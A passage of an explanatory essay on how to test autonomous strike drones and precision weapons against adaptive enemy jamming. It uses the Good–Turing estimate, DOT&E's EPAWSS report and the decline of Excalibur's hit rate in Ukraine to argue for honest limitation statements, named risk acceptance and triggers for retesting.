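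If the 60 flights represent half of the expected missions, the rate of wrong strikes across all missions could still be as high as 52%. Planners should calculate this rate separately from the hit rate, which counts a drone that hits an empty field and a drone that hits a village equally as failures. The combined attack is the most likely to cause a strike on a village, because the crew can no longer call the drone back.

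### Estimating the threats nobody has met

The calculations so far assume that the planner knows what the untested conditions are. For threats that nobody has met yet, there is a simple estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Suppose crews have recorded 50 encounters with enemy countermeasures, and six types of countermeasure appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will involve a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of encounters. Here that is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%.

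This works because the next encounter should be a surprise about as often as one picked at random from the 50 would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 49. That person would have been surprised only if none of the other 49 was of the same type, which is true for six of the 50 encounters.

If the 50 encounters are typical of future missions, the planner can set aside 12% for unknown types and scale the other shares down to total 88%. This widens the drone's range slightly, from 41.5–91.5% to 36.5–92.5%. The 12% covers all unknown types together, which could be one common threat that the crews happened to miss or dozens of rare ones, and some of them may be harmless.

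The estimate also depends on how finely the crews sort their encounters. If they record every kind of jamming as "jamming", few types will appear only once and the estimate will look reassuring. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 78 categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples. With an even finer split, about 95% of expected use fell into categories with fewer than five examples, though that figure depends heavily on the choice of categories.

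*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical rule that developers can count a failure as new if their existing fixes would not deal with it. By that rule, two jammers count as one type if the same software update would defeat both.

A team that recalculates the estimate after every flight, and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, may end the test early by luck, because each recalculation is another chance for the estimate to fall below 5% by accident. The researchers' method also addresses this mistake. It produces an upper limit that holds at every point in the test, so the team can check it as often as it likes.

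### Why an enemy breaks the estimate

The method of Li and colleagues still assumes that each new case comes independently from the same fixed mix of cases. They extend it to tests whose mix differs from real use, as long as the testers know how the two differ. For a coding assistant, a sample of past user requests may be close enough to real use. An enemy, however, deliberately changes the mix in ways the testers don't know.

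For example, suppose the adversary uses only familiar methods over the next 50 encounters while preparing a better decoy for an offensive. Four of the six types that had been seen only once turn up again and no new type appears, so the estimated chance that the next encounter will involve a new type falls from 12% to 2% (two types out of 100 encounters). The estimate is still 2% when the offensive begins, and on the first day the adversary uses the new decoy against every drone.

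Copying also distorts the count. When one gun crew finds a trick that works, neighbouring crews adopt it, so 30 reports of the trick come from one discovery instead of 30 independent ones.

There is some evidence that the estimate can still work when the tester adapts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of inputs and concentrating on those that reveal something new. The fuzzer ran on six programs for a total of about eight months, and the estimates became more accurate as the testing continued. But the programs being tested did not change in response. The estimates also measured only the chance that this fuzzer would find something new, which may be very different from the chance that a human attacker would.

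The 12% for the strike drone is therefore a useful warning that the threat list is incomplete. A lower figure later would not prove that the list is complete, especially if the enemy has been quiet.

### The F-15's electronic warfare suite

The US Air Force had to make this kind of decision about the Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS), which protects its F-15 fighters. EPAWSS detects and locates enemy radars and can jam them. The F-15 has a crew, but the gap in the evidence would have been the same for an uncrewed aircraft.

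DOT&E completed a classified report on EPAWSS in July 2024. Its public summary, *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, calls the suite operationally effective "in the environment in which it was tested" but adds that "performance is unknown in modern combat environments", because the ability to test in them is lacking.

Flights over Florida and Nevada produced useful data on how well EPAWSS located radars and on whether missions succeeded, but they could not establish how well its jamming worked, partly because the threats on the ranges were inadequate. The Air Force had also failed to collect data on how effective the aircraft were without EPAWSS, so there was no baseline.

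Testers tried the jamming in a laboratory against two simulators that reacted to it. The results were inconsistent with the flight results, and DOT&E concluded only that the jamming was "potentially effective".

The evidence on cyberattacks was also limited. The attackers had no significant effect during a cooperative test on an aircraft in a hangar, so the testers replaced the planned adversarial test with interviews of aircrew and maintainers. That may have been a sensible use of their time, but the assessment of cyber survivability now depends mostly on the cooperative test.

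DOT&E recommended testing the jamming against modern simulators, with comparison data, during follow-on tests of the F-15EX. DOT&E's *F-15EX Eagle II* reports that evaluators could not use data from a large exercise in fiscal 2025 because the events were not operationally representative, and that the office still had no follow-on data for judging the aircraft's effectiveness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* reports that the Air Force had meanwhile approved full-rate production of EPAWSS in early 2025 and awarded Boeing a $615.8 million contract to install it.

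Buying EPAWSS may still have been the right decision. It replaces three older pieces of equipment, and crews would have had to keep relying on those while they waited for better ranges. But that argument depends on EPAWSS being better than what it replaces, and flights comparing it with the old equipment would have strengthened the Air Force's case.

### How a summary loses the second half

DOT&E's summary describes EPAWSS as effective, suitable and survivable. The second half of the verdict is worrying, but people who shorten it tend to keep only the reassuring first half.

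BAE Systems' *Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System for F-15 aircraft completes operational testing* (2024) described the end of the tests as "validating the game-changing capabilities" of the product. The company couldn't have quoted the qualifier in DOT&E's report, which DOT&E finished three months later, but completing a test doesn't validate anything until someone has evaluated the results.

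Breaking Defense (2025) correctly reported that EPAWSS had completed operational testing. It also explained that a full-rate production decision typically reflects a mature design and confidence in the manufacturing process. Neither point establishes that EPAWSS works against modern threats, though readers could easily take both as signs that it does.

Air & Space Forces Magazine kept the qualifier, even in its headline, but changed its meaning slightly. DOT&E had written that performance was unknown, while the magazine wrote that the "full capability" was unknown. The magazine's wording suggests that the suite is at least as good as the test results, and perhaps better, when its performance might be worse. The magazine had some reason for this wording, since the Air Force also avoids showing everything the suite can do where foreign observers might be watching. But weak threats on a test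 range can hide a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

A qualifier is less likely to be dropped if it is part of the main claim. FlightGlobal quotes DOT&E's later verdict that a new US Navy jammer performed at least as well as the old one "against the threats tested on the open-air test ranges". The equivalent for the strike drone would be "Across the half of expected missions that we could test, the drone hit its target about 83% of the time."

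### Writing the limitation down

The fuller version belongs in a limitation statement. DOT&E's *Test Limitations*, from the same older guidebook as its advice on threats, defines a limitation as a constraint that makes the test differ from the expected conditions of use and so could change the results. Planners have to explain specifically how each limitation will affect the conclusions. DOT&E's planning template says they should also name the operational question it affects.

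DOT&E illustrates this with an imaginary naval missile, the Sea Shark. The targets on the range can't match the speed and altitude of the most common enemy missiles. In its example, DOT&E explains that the targets may not stress the Sea Shark as much as the real threat would, which calls into question the relevance of the results. A statement that mentioned only the targets' "lower fidelity" would be weak because it would leave this out.

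The Sea Shark also has to defend against several missiles at once, but the range can't launch and track that many targets. In DOT&E's worked example, planners promise to simulate large raids once the first operational tests have validated the simulation, and to upgrade the range before the next round of tests. Upgrading the range is the better plan, because the first tests can include only small raids and so can't show that the simulation is accurate for large ones.

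The following model statement for the strike drone includes the size of the untested share and the name of whoever accepts the risk, both of which the official examples lack. All the details are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tested | Software version 4.2, in daylight over farmland: 19 hits in 20 flights without jamming and 15 in 20 against jammers more than 20 years old. |
| Simulated only | Loss of satellite navigation for up to 20 minutes. The team checked the model against 12 real flights, none of them with spoofing or in strong wind. |
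| Untested | Combined jamming and spoofing, which crew reports from September 2026 suggest on about half of missions. Night flights. |
| Consequence | Mission success in daylight could be anywhere from 30% to 97%. There is no evidence on how often the drone would strike the wrong target under the combined attack. |
| Next step | Twenty flights under the combined attack by 31 January 2027. Until then, no flights within 5 kilometres of a village. |
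| Who accepts the risk | The brigade commander, by name, for this stretch of front and this software version, until 31 January 2027. |

The "simulated only" row keeps people from adding 500 simulated hits to 34 real ones. It also needs to record the simulation's limits. In its latest comments on missile defence, DOT&E asks for accredited simulations with "well understood and documented limitations".

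The restriction on flights near villages relies on the drone's own estimate of its position, so it is weak protection against spoofing. Its 5-kilometre margin matches the largest position error in the threat model, so a larger error could defeat it.

### Accepting the risk

Testers can describe the risk, but the people who decide to use the system should be the ones to accept it. With EPAWSS, DOT&E wrote the report and the Air Force made the production decision. This separation lets testers report bad news without having to cancel a programme, and prevents a programme manager from treating an independent report as permission.

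The acceptable level of risk should be set before the test. DOT&E (2010) required this in guidance on information and business systems, where the amount of testing depends on the risk to the mission. The military's test agencies had to document that risk, then agree on its level with DOT&E early on. If nobody has set a threshold before the results arrive, a programme under pressure will be tempted to accept whatever the drone scored.

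Different people may need to accept different risks. A procurement official can reasonably accept that some cheap drones will miss and waste money. A commander who can stop the flights should decide, with legal advice, whether to accept the risk of hitting a village, because the villagers have no say in the decision. Each acceptance should expire on a fixed date or when the software changes, since the evidence behind it goes out of date.

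Crews need the statement too. According to DAU, operational testing is supposed to help users understand a system's capabilities and limitations, as well as inform fielding decisions. A crew that has seen only "85%" has no reason to be suspicious when the drone loses its link near a known spoofing unit. Reading the "untested" row might lead the crew to send a reconnaissance drone first.

### What use is a range of 30% to 97%?

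Programme managers may object that complete testing is impossible and that such a wide range is no help to anyone. They are right that complete testing is impossible. There are far too many combinations to test, so buyers who insisted on it could never field such a system. Sparrow and colleagues add that testers probably can't draw a representative sample either, because the relevant frequencies are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary".

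The range is enough to settle some decisions. If the drones are so cheap that five hits in 20 would be acceptable, the mission needs a success rate of only 25%, and even the lower limit of 30% meets that. If the two tested conditions stay in the same proportion, this holds until the combined attack occurs on more than about 58% of missions. If the mission needs 98%, the drone falls short even at the upper limit, and no more flights are needed to establish that.

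For requirements in between, the calculation shows which test to run next. Each condition widens the range by its share of missions multiplied by the width of its own confidence interval. The last column of the table shows how much 20 more flights would narrow the range. It assumes that the first two success rates stay the same and that the drone hits on ten of the 20 flights under the combined attack, the least informative result possible.

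| Condition | Share of missions | Range for success rate | Adds to the total width | Narrowing from 20 more flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 20% | 75% to almost 100% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Old jammers | 30% | 51% to 91% | 12 points | 4 points |
| Combined jamming and spoofing | 50% | 0% to 100% | 50 points | 27 points |

Even five flights under the combined attack would narrow the range by at least 10 points, and by 24 if the drone hit every time or missed every time. That is more than the programme would gain from 20 further flights in both of the other conditions together. Yet a programme is most likely to add flights in those other conditions, because the test site already has the equipment and the drone will probably do well. DOT&E asks for a "defensible rationale for test adequacy", and a table like this one is a simple way to provide it.

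If no range can stage the combined attack, testers can still collect evidence about parts of it. Sparrow and colleagues recommend building an argument from all the available information, as engineers do for explosives. Those engineers need to show that the chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in a million, and they could never run enough trials to show this by testing alone. For the drone, a chamber test might show that the receiver detects false positions, and a simulation that runs the real software might show that the drone then turns back.

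Each step in such an argument needs its own evidence, and the weakest step limits the conclusion. Even if the receiver detects all 20 false positions in the chamber, it could still miss up to 14% of such signals, at 95% confidence. The comparison with explosives is also limited, because an adversary, unlike an explosive, can study the safety analysis and look for the step that the engineers got wrong.

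## Keeping the assessment current after fielding

An enemy who finds the weak step can make a sound assessment wrong within weeks, even if the drone hasn't changed. New software, a different camera or less experienced crews can do the same, but the drone's owners know when they make those changes. The first sign that the enemy has found the weak step may be a run of misses that each crew puts down to bad luck.

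### How Excalibur stopped working

The best public record of such a change concerns Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Ukrainian researchers counted how often it hit while Russian forces learned to jam its GPS signal. Excalibur is not an autonomous system, because the crew enters the target's coordinates before firing and the shell only steers towards them.

The researchers' reports are confidential, but The New York Times saw one, and Kyiv Post summarises the figures the Times published. They cover nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. The Washington Post, which obtained Ukrainian assessments, reports that the rate fell from over 50% to under 10% and that the assessments attributed the fall to GPS jamming.

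The study also includes the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many landed unobserved. Suppose crews fired 100 shells in August and observers saw 50 land, three of them on target. The observed hit rate would be 6%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. If the unobserved shells hit as often as shells did in January, the overall rate would be roughly 30%, still a steep fall but a much smaller one.

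Other accounts also report a fall, but differ on its starting point and speed. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, report a fall from 70% at first to 6% by August 2023. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to Congress, says the same fall took six weeks, but Defense One (2024) quoted him that month as saying it took "a matter of a few months". He credits Watling for his examples, so the two accounts are not independent measurements.

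Jamming was probably not the only cause. Kyiv Post points out that crews may have skipped some of the slow calculations that Excalibur needs, and that the newspapers don't explain how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, although some of them don't use GPS. The reported cost per hit rose only about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a ninefold fall in the hit rate should have raised it ninefold if the price of a shell stayed the same.

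Still, the main finding has support from outside the study. Lieutenant General Antonio Aguto, who coordinated military aid to Ukraine, confirmed in December 2023 that jamming had become a challenge for some American precision weapons (Defense One, 2023).

### A slow decline or a bad week

Suppose the hit rate fell by the same proportion every month. If *s*₀ is the rate at the start and *h* is the time in which it halves, the rate after *t* months is:

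*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A fall from 55% to 6% in seven months gives an *h* of about 2.2 months. If a company measured 55% and then waited a year for its next range booking, its shell would by then hit about 1% of the time. Even after 33 days, the US Army's new average wait, the rate would fall to 39%.

The formula can also estimate how long a test result stays valid. If the strike drone hits on 75% of missions against jammers and needs to hit on 40%, it would meet that requirement for about two months at Excalibur's rate of decline. A different weapon may decline faster or slower, but two months is a better starting guess than assuming the result holds for the life of the programme.

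However, the decline may not have been steady. According to *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article from The Economist, shells suddenly began to fail in March 2023, and weeks went by without a successful hit. The two accounts could both be true if jammers reached each front at a different time. Crews on each front would then have seen a sudden drop, while the average across all three fell gradually.

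A sudden drop is harder to plan for. A test in February could be accurate that day and useless by the end of March. If testers repeat it every two months, a sudden drop will go undetected for a month on average. The drone's approval therefore needs both an expiry date, to deal with slow decline, and a list of events that trigger a new test before that date.

### How long the repairs lasted

Ukrainian crews had largely given up on Excalibur before the United States stopped supplying it in late 2023. Fixing the shell is taking much longer. *U.S. Army partnerships bring critical Assured PNT capabilities to American soldiers* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the US Army was working on upgrades for jammed conditions in May 2025. HigherGov's *Precision Artillery Munitions*, a summary of the Army's budget request for fiscal 2026, lists better navigation and receivers for M-code, a military GPS signal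 that better resists jamming and spoofing. The first shells under the fiscal 2026 contract are due in April 2027, three years and eight months after the 6% figure.

The same summary still describes Excalibur as "designed to be resistant to GPS jamming", without naming a jammer or a date. Neither the summary nor Wilson gives results for an upgraded shell against current Russian equipment.

Another version of the Excalibur shell would use its own sensor to search for vehicles, so it would depend less on GPS. Molinelli (2025) reports in *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* that the sensor passed a design test in late 2025. A large part of the difficulty is building a sensor that survives the shock of being fired from a gun, and the shell is still in development. According to *Russia’s Jamming of American Weapons in Ukraine*, Doug Bush, then the US Army's acquisition chief, drew the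 broader lesson that a precision weapon needs "multiple ways to guide it to its target".

Replacing hardware is slow partly because there is so much of it. Wilson reports that the US Army has over 300,000 older GPS receivers and took delivery of about 27,000 M-code receivers in one fiscal year. At that rate, replacing all the older ones would take about 11 years. Updating software is much faster where the hardware allows it. The Army sent out an update that helped two common types of older receiver cope with interference.

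Quick repairs can also stop working quickly. The JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, surprised Russian forces when it reached Ukraine in February 2023, but its success rate dropped within weeks. An improved version arrived in May. Russian forces then increased their countermeasures, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July. The Washington Post reports that the rate was still above 60% for much of the year. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the May repair had lasted about two months.

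A third weapon, the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, seems to have been out of date when it arrived. Washington approved the funding in February 2023, and Ukraine was reportedly using the weapon a year later (Defense One, 2024). By then Russian forces had practiced for a year against other GPS-guided weapons. The bomb failed for several reasons, including jamming, even though nearly 90% of the air-dropped bombs hit their targets. The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine* suggests that the ground-launched version suffers more from losing GPS because it flies almost twice as far. Test results from the air-dropped version were therefore poor evidence of how the rocket-launched version would perform. An upgraded version was later reported to be on its way to Ukraine.

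### Watching the threat

*Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024) concludes that keeping a technological advantage depends on updating systems rapidly in the field. Someone first has to notice that an update is needed. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) that programmes often set their requirements against one threat and face a different one in operational tests years later.

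The board proposed that senior acquisition officials fund permanent teams to work with the intelligence agencies on tracking emerging threats. Each of these officials oversees a family of weapons, so they know what those systems depend on and can ask for the relevant intelligence.

The teams would separate what changes slowly from what changes quickly. For the strike drone, a truck-mounted jammer's generator and antenna limit its power output, so a planner can set requirements years ahead with some confidence. The jammer's software controls which signals it sends and when, and a new version could arrive next week, so the drone's own software has to be just as easy to change.

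If a threat exceeds what the programme planned for, the board wants a formal risk assessment, which ends either in accepting the risk or in planning an upgrade. Excalibur shows why somebody also needs the authority to restrict the weapon or stop its use, since an upgrade that takes three years does not help a crew this week.

The board also noted that testing often ends with the operational tests, although people learn a great deal about a system once troops use it. It recommended that new systems report their own performance and that the Pentagon keep the data from training and operations in one repository. These recommendations are not binding, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is binding on programmes. It requires regression tests after software changes, to check that existing functions still work.

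### What should trigger a new test

For each mission, the strike drone's log should record the software version, the location, the launch method, the drone's own estimate of its route and any signals it received. It should also record the result as a hit, a miss or unknown. Unknown results need their own category because counting them as misses understates the drone's performance, and leaving them out can skew the hit rate in either direction.

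The planner then decides which events will trigger a new test, and does so before the first mission, while nobody has a reason to argue about them. The values in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Immediate response | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 hits in a batch of 20 missions under jamming | Restrict flights on that front | The latest enemy signals, with and without the jammer |
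| A countermeasure that is not in the threat model | Warn crews and add it to the model | The new attack, alone and with attacks on the drone's fallback |
| A strike on the wrong target | Stop flights near civilians | The conditions of that flight, then variations of them |
| New software or a new part | Keep the old version in service | All recorded failures, then new attacks |
| A new season, front or launch method | Treat the old approval as expired | Whatever differs from the earlier tests |
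| The enemy recovers an intact drone | Assume that he will study it | Attacks by a red team with a drone to take apart |
| More than a quarter of results unknown | Send a second drone to watch a sample | Nothing until the results are clearer |

The first trigger needs a threshold that catches real changes without frequent false alarms. If the drone's true hit rate is still 75%, a batch of 20 will have fewer than ten hits only about once in 250 batches. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the first full batch has about a three-in-four chance of setting off the trigger.

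This rule would usually miss a smaller decline. If the true hit rate fell to 60%, only about 13% of batches would trigger it. A second rule, triggered by fewer than 65 hits in 100 missions, would catch that decline about four times in five, though only after 100 missions. Each batch should come from similar missions, because a move to a quieter front could hide a real decline.

Without a rule like this, crews make their own. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said of the failed ground-launched weapon that soldiers fighting for their lives will "try it three times" and then throw it aside. That is understandable, but three misses are weak evidence that a weapon doesn't work, because with a true hit rate of 55%, about one crew in 11 would miss with its first three shots.

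### Retesting without waiting for new equipment

The test range has to keep up with the enemy as well. Watling and Sylvia describe programmable radios that can carry out many electronic warfare tasks with a change of software. A range with such radios could load a new signal instead of ordering a new jammer. This works only if someone has recorded the enemy's signal and the radio can transmit at the right frequencies and power. Testers also need to compare what the radio sends with the recording.

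Transmitting a copy of an enemy signal in the open could reveal to the enemy that it was recorded. Watling and Sylvia suggest moving some electronic warfare training into simulation for a similar reason. Parts of this procedure already exist. HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Agile Systems Development* describes US Army funding for tools that flag new threats and help engineers reprogram equipment.

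Testers should keep a library of every failure that they or crews have found, and test each new version of the drone's software against all of them. Suppose the library holds 60 failures and testers repeat each one 20 times in simulation. At 20 minutes per flight, with 50 simulations running at once, the whole set takes eight hours, so engineers could load a new version in the evening and read the results in the morning. Failures that involve the antenna or the camera lens still need to be tested on real equipment.

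Passing the old cases is only a minimum, as the retrained KataGo showed, so the red team also needs time with each important update.

If the drone fails, a commander may not need to withdraw it altogether. Ukrainian forces have sometimes used drones to attack known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, which restores some of the conditions the rockets need to be accurate. A commander could similarly limit the strike drone to fronts where crews have seen no spoofing, and remove the limit once a new version passes its tests. The readiness calculation should include each change.

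### Combat as a test

The war in Ukraine provides much of what test ranges lack, such as crowded radio frequencies, frightened crews and an enemy who is trying to win. It also provides larger samples. Ukrainian forces fired nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells, more than any test range would fire to measure how the hit rate changed.

Foreign companies can get some of this evidence through Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. In July 2025 it invited them to send equipment for troops to try at the front, and offered to report back on how the equipment performed. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, said allies would be able to train their AI models on Ukrainian combat data.

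Such data has three weaknesses. The first is that its labels can be wrong. Atalan and Jensen calculate in *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* that Ukraine intercepted 84.1% of Russian missiles and drones between September 2022 and October 2024. But that figure includes weapons that went missing, probably because of electronic warfare. It reasonably measures how many weapons failed to get through, but not how well interceptors work. A developer who trained software to treat all these losses as interceptions would be giving it some wrong examples.

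Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to find. Outsiders can't check what the Excalibur researchers counted as a hit, and the people who shared the assessments hoped that publicity would bring them better weapons. The figures may still be right, but these are reasons to want the raw data. Companies can also choose to publish only the favorable reports from the front.

Finally, the evidence concerns one enemy and one set of users. Without GPS, the JDAM is supposed to land within 30 metres of its target about half the time, if the aircraft gives it an accurate starting position and the flight lasts no more than 100 seconds. Some in Ukraine missed by about 1.2 kilometres. Kyiv Post notes that it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-era jets could give the bomb everything a Western aircraft would. The same bomb might therefore be more accurate when dropped from an F-16, or less accurate against a Chinese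 jammer that works differently.

Developers can use the dates in their data to measure how quickly their software becomes less accurate. They train one version on data up to the end of June, then test it separately on July, August and September. If it recognises 90% of guns in July and 70% in September, they know roughly how often to retrain it. Mixing the months before dividing the data into training and test sets would hide this decline, because the software would already have been trained on examples of September's camouflage.

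### Field first or test first?

Patt argues that software has to change at the pace of the war. He testified that Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones succeed about 50% of the time, while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. Units with their own programmers may also have better pilots and equipment, so the gap probably overstates the value of fast updates. Patt also gave two different figures for the useful life of a Ukrainian radio, about three months in writing and about three weeks in remarks reported by Defense One, but both are far shorter than a normal test programme.

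People who want independent testing first can point to the ground-launched bomb. Troops learned from failed strikes in combat about a problem that a trial against current jamming might have found. Rushing a system into use is even harder to defend when a mistake could harm civilians.

This dispute also affects who does the testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said that some of its work was redundant or not required by law, and that this work slowed the fielding of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that it might leave the office unable to oversee important programmes.

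The long waits described by drone companies came from restrictions on ranges and jamming. A smaller office with fewer evaluators may mean fewer reviews and less paperwork, but it would not remove those restrictions or supply modern jammers. Fast fielding also needs people who will analyse the results honestly. The manufacturer wants to sell the next batch, and the programme office wants to show that its choice was right, so neither should be the only one analysing the log.

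How much to test a drone before fielding it depends partly on when the enemy can start developing a countermeasure. If the enemy has to encounter the drone first, a month of testing uses up little of its useful life. If existing enemy jammers already work against it, every month of delay makes the threat model older, as seems to have happened with the ground-launched bomb. Testers can find out which case applies by first flying the drone against the most recent enemy signals.

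A small update that passes the overnight tests could then fly the next day on missions far from civilians, with an independent check due within 30 days. If nobody has completed the check by then, the approval lapses and crews go back to the previous version, or stop flying if the previous version no longer works.
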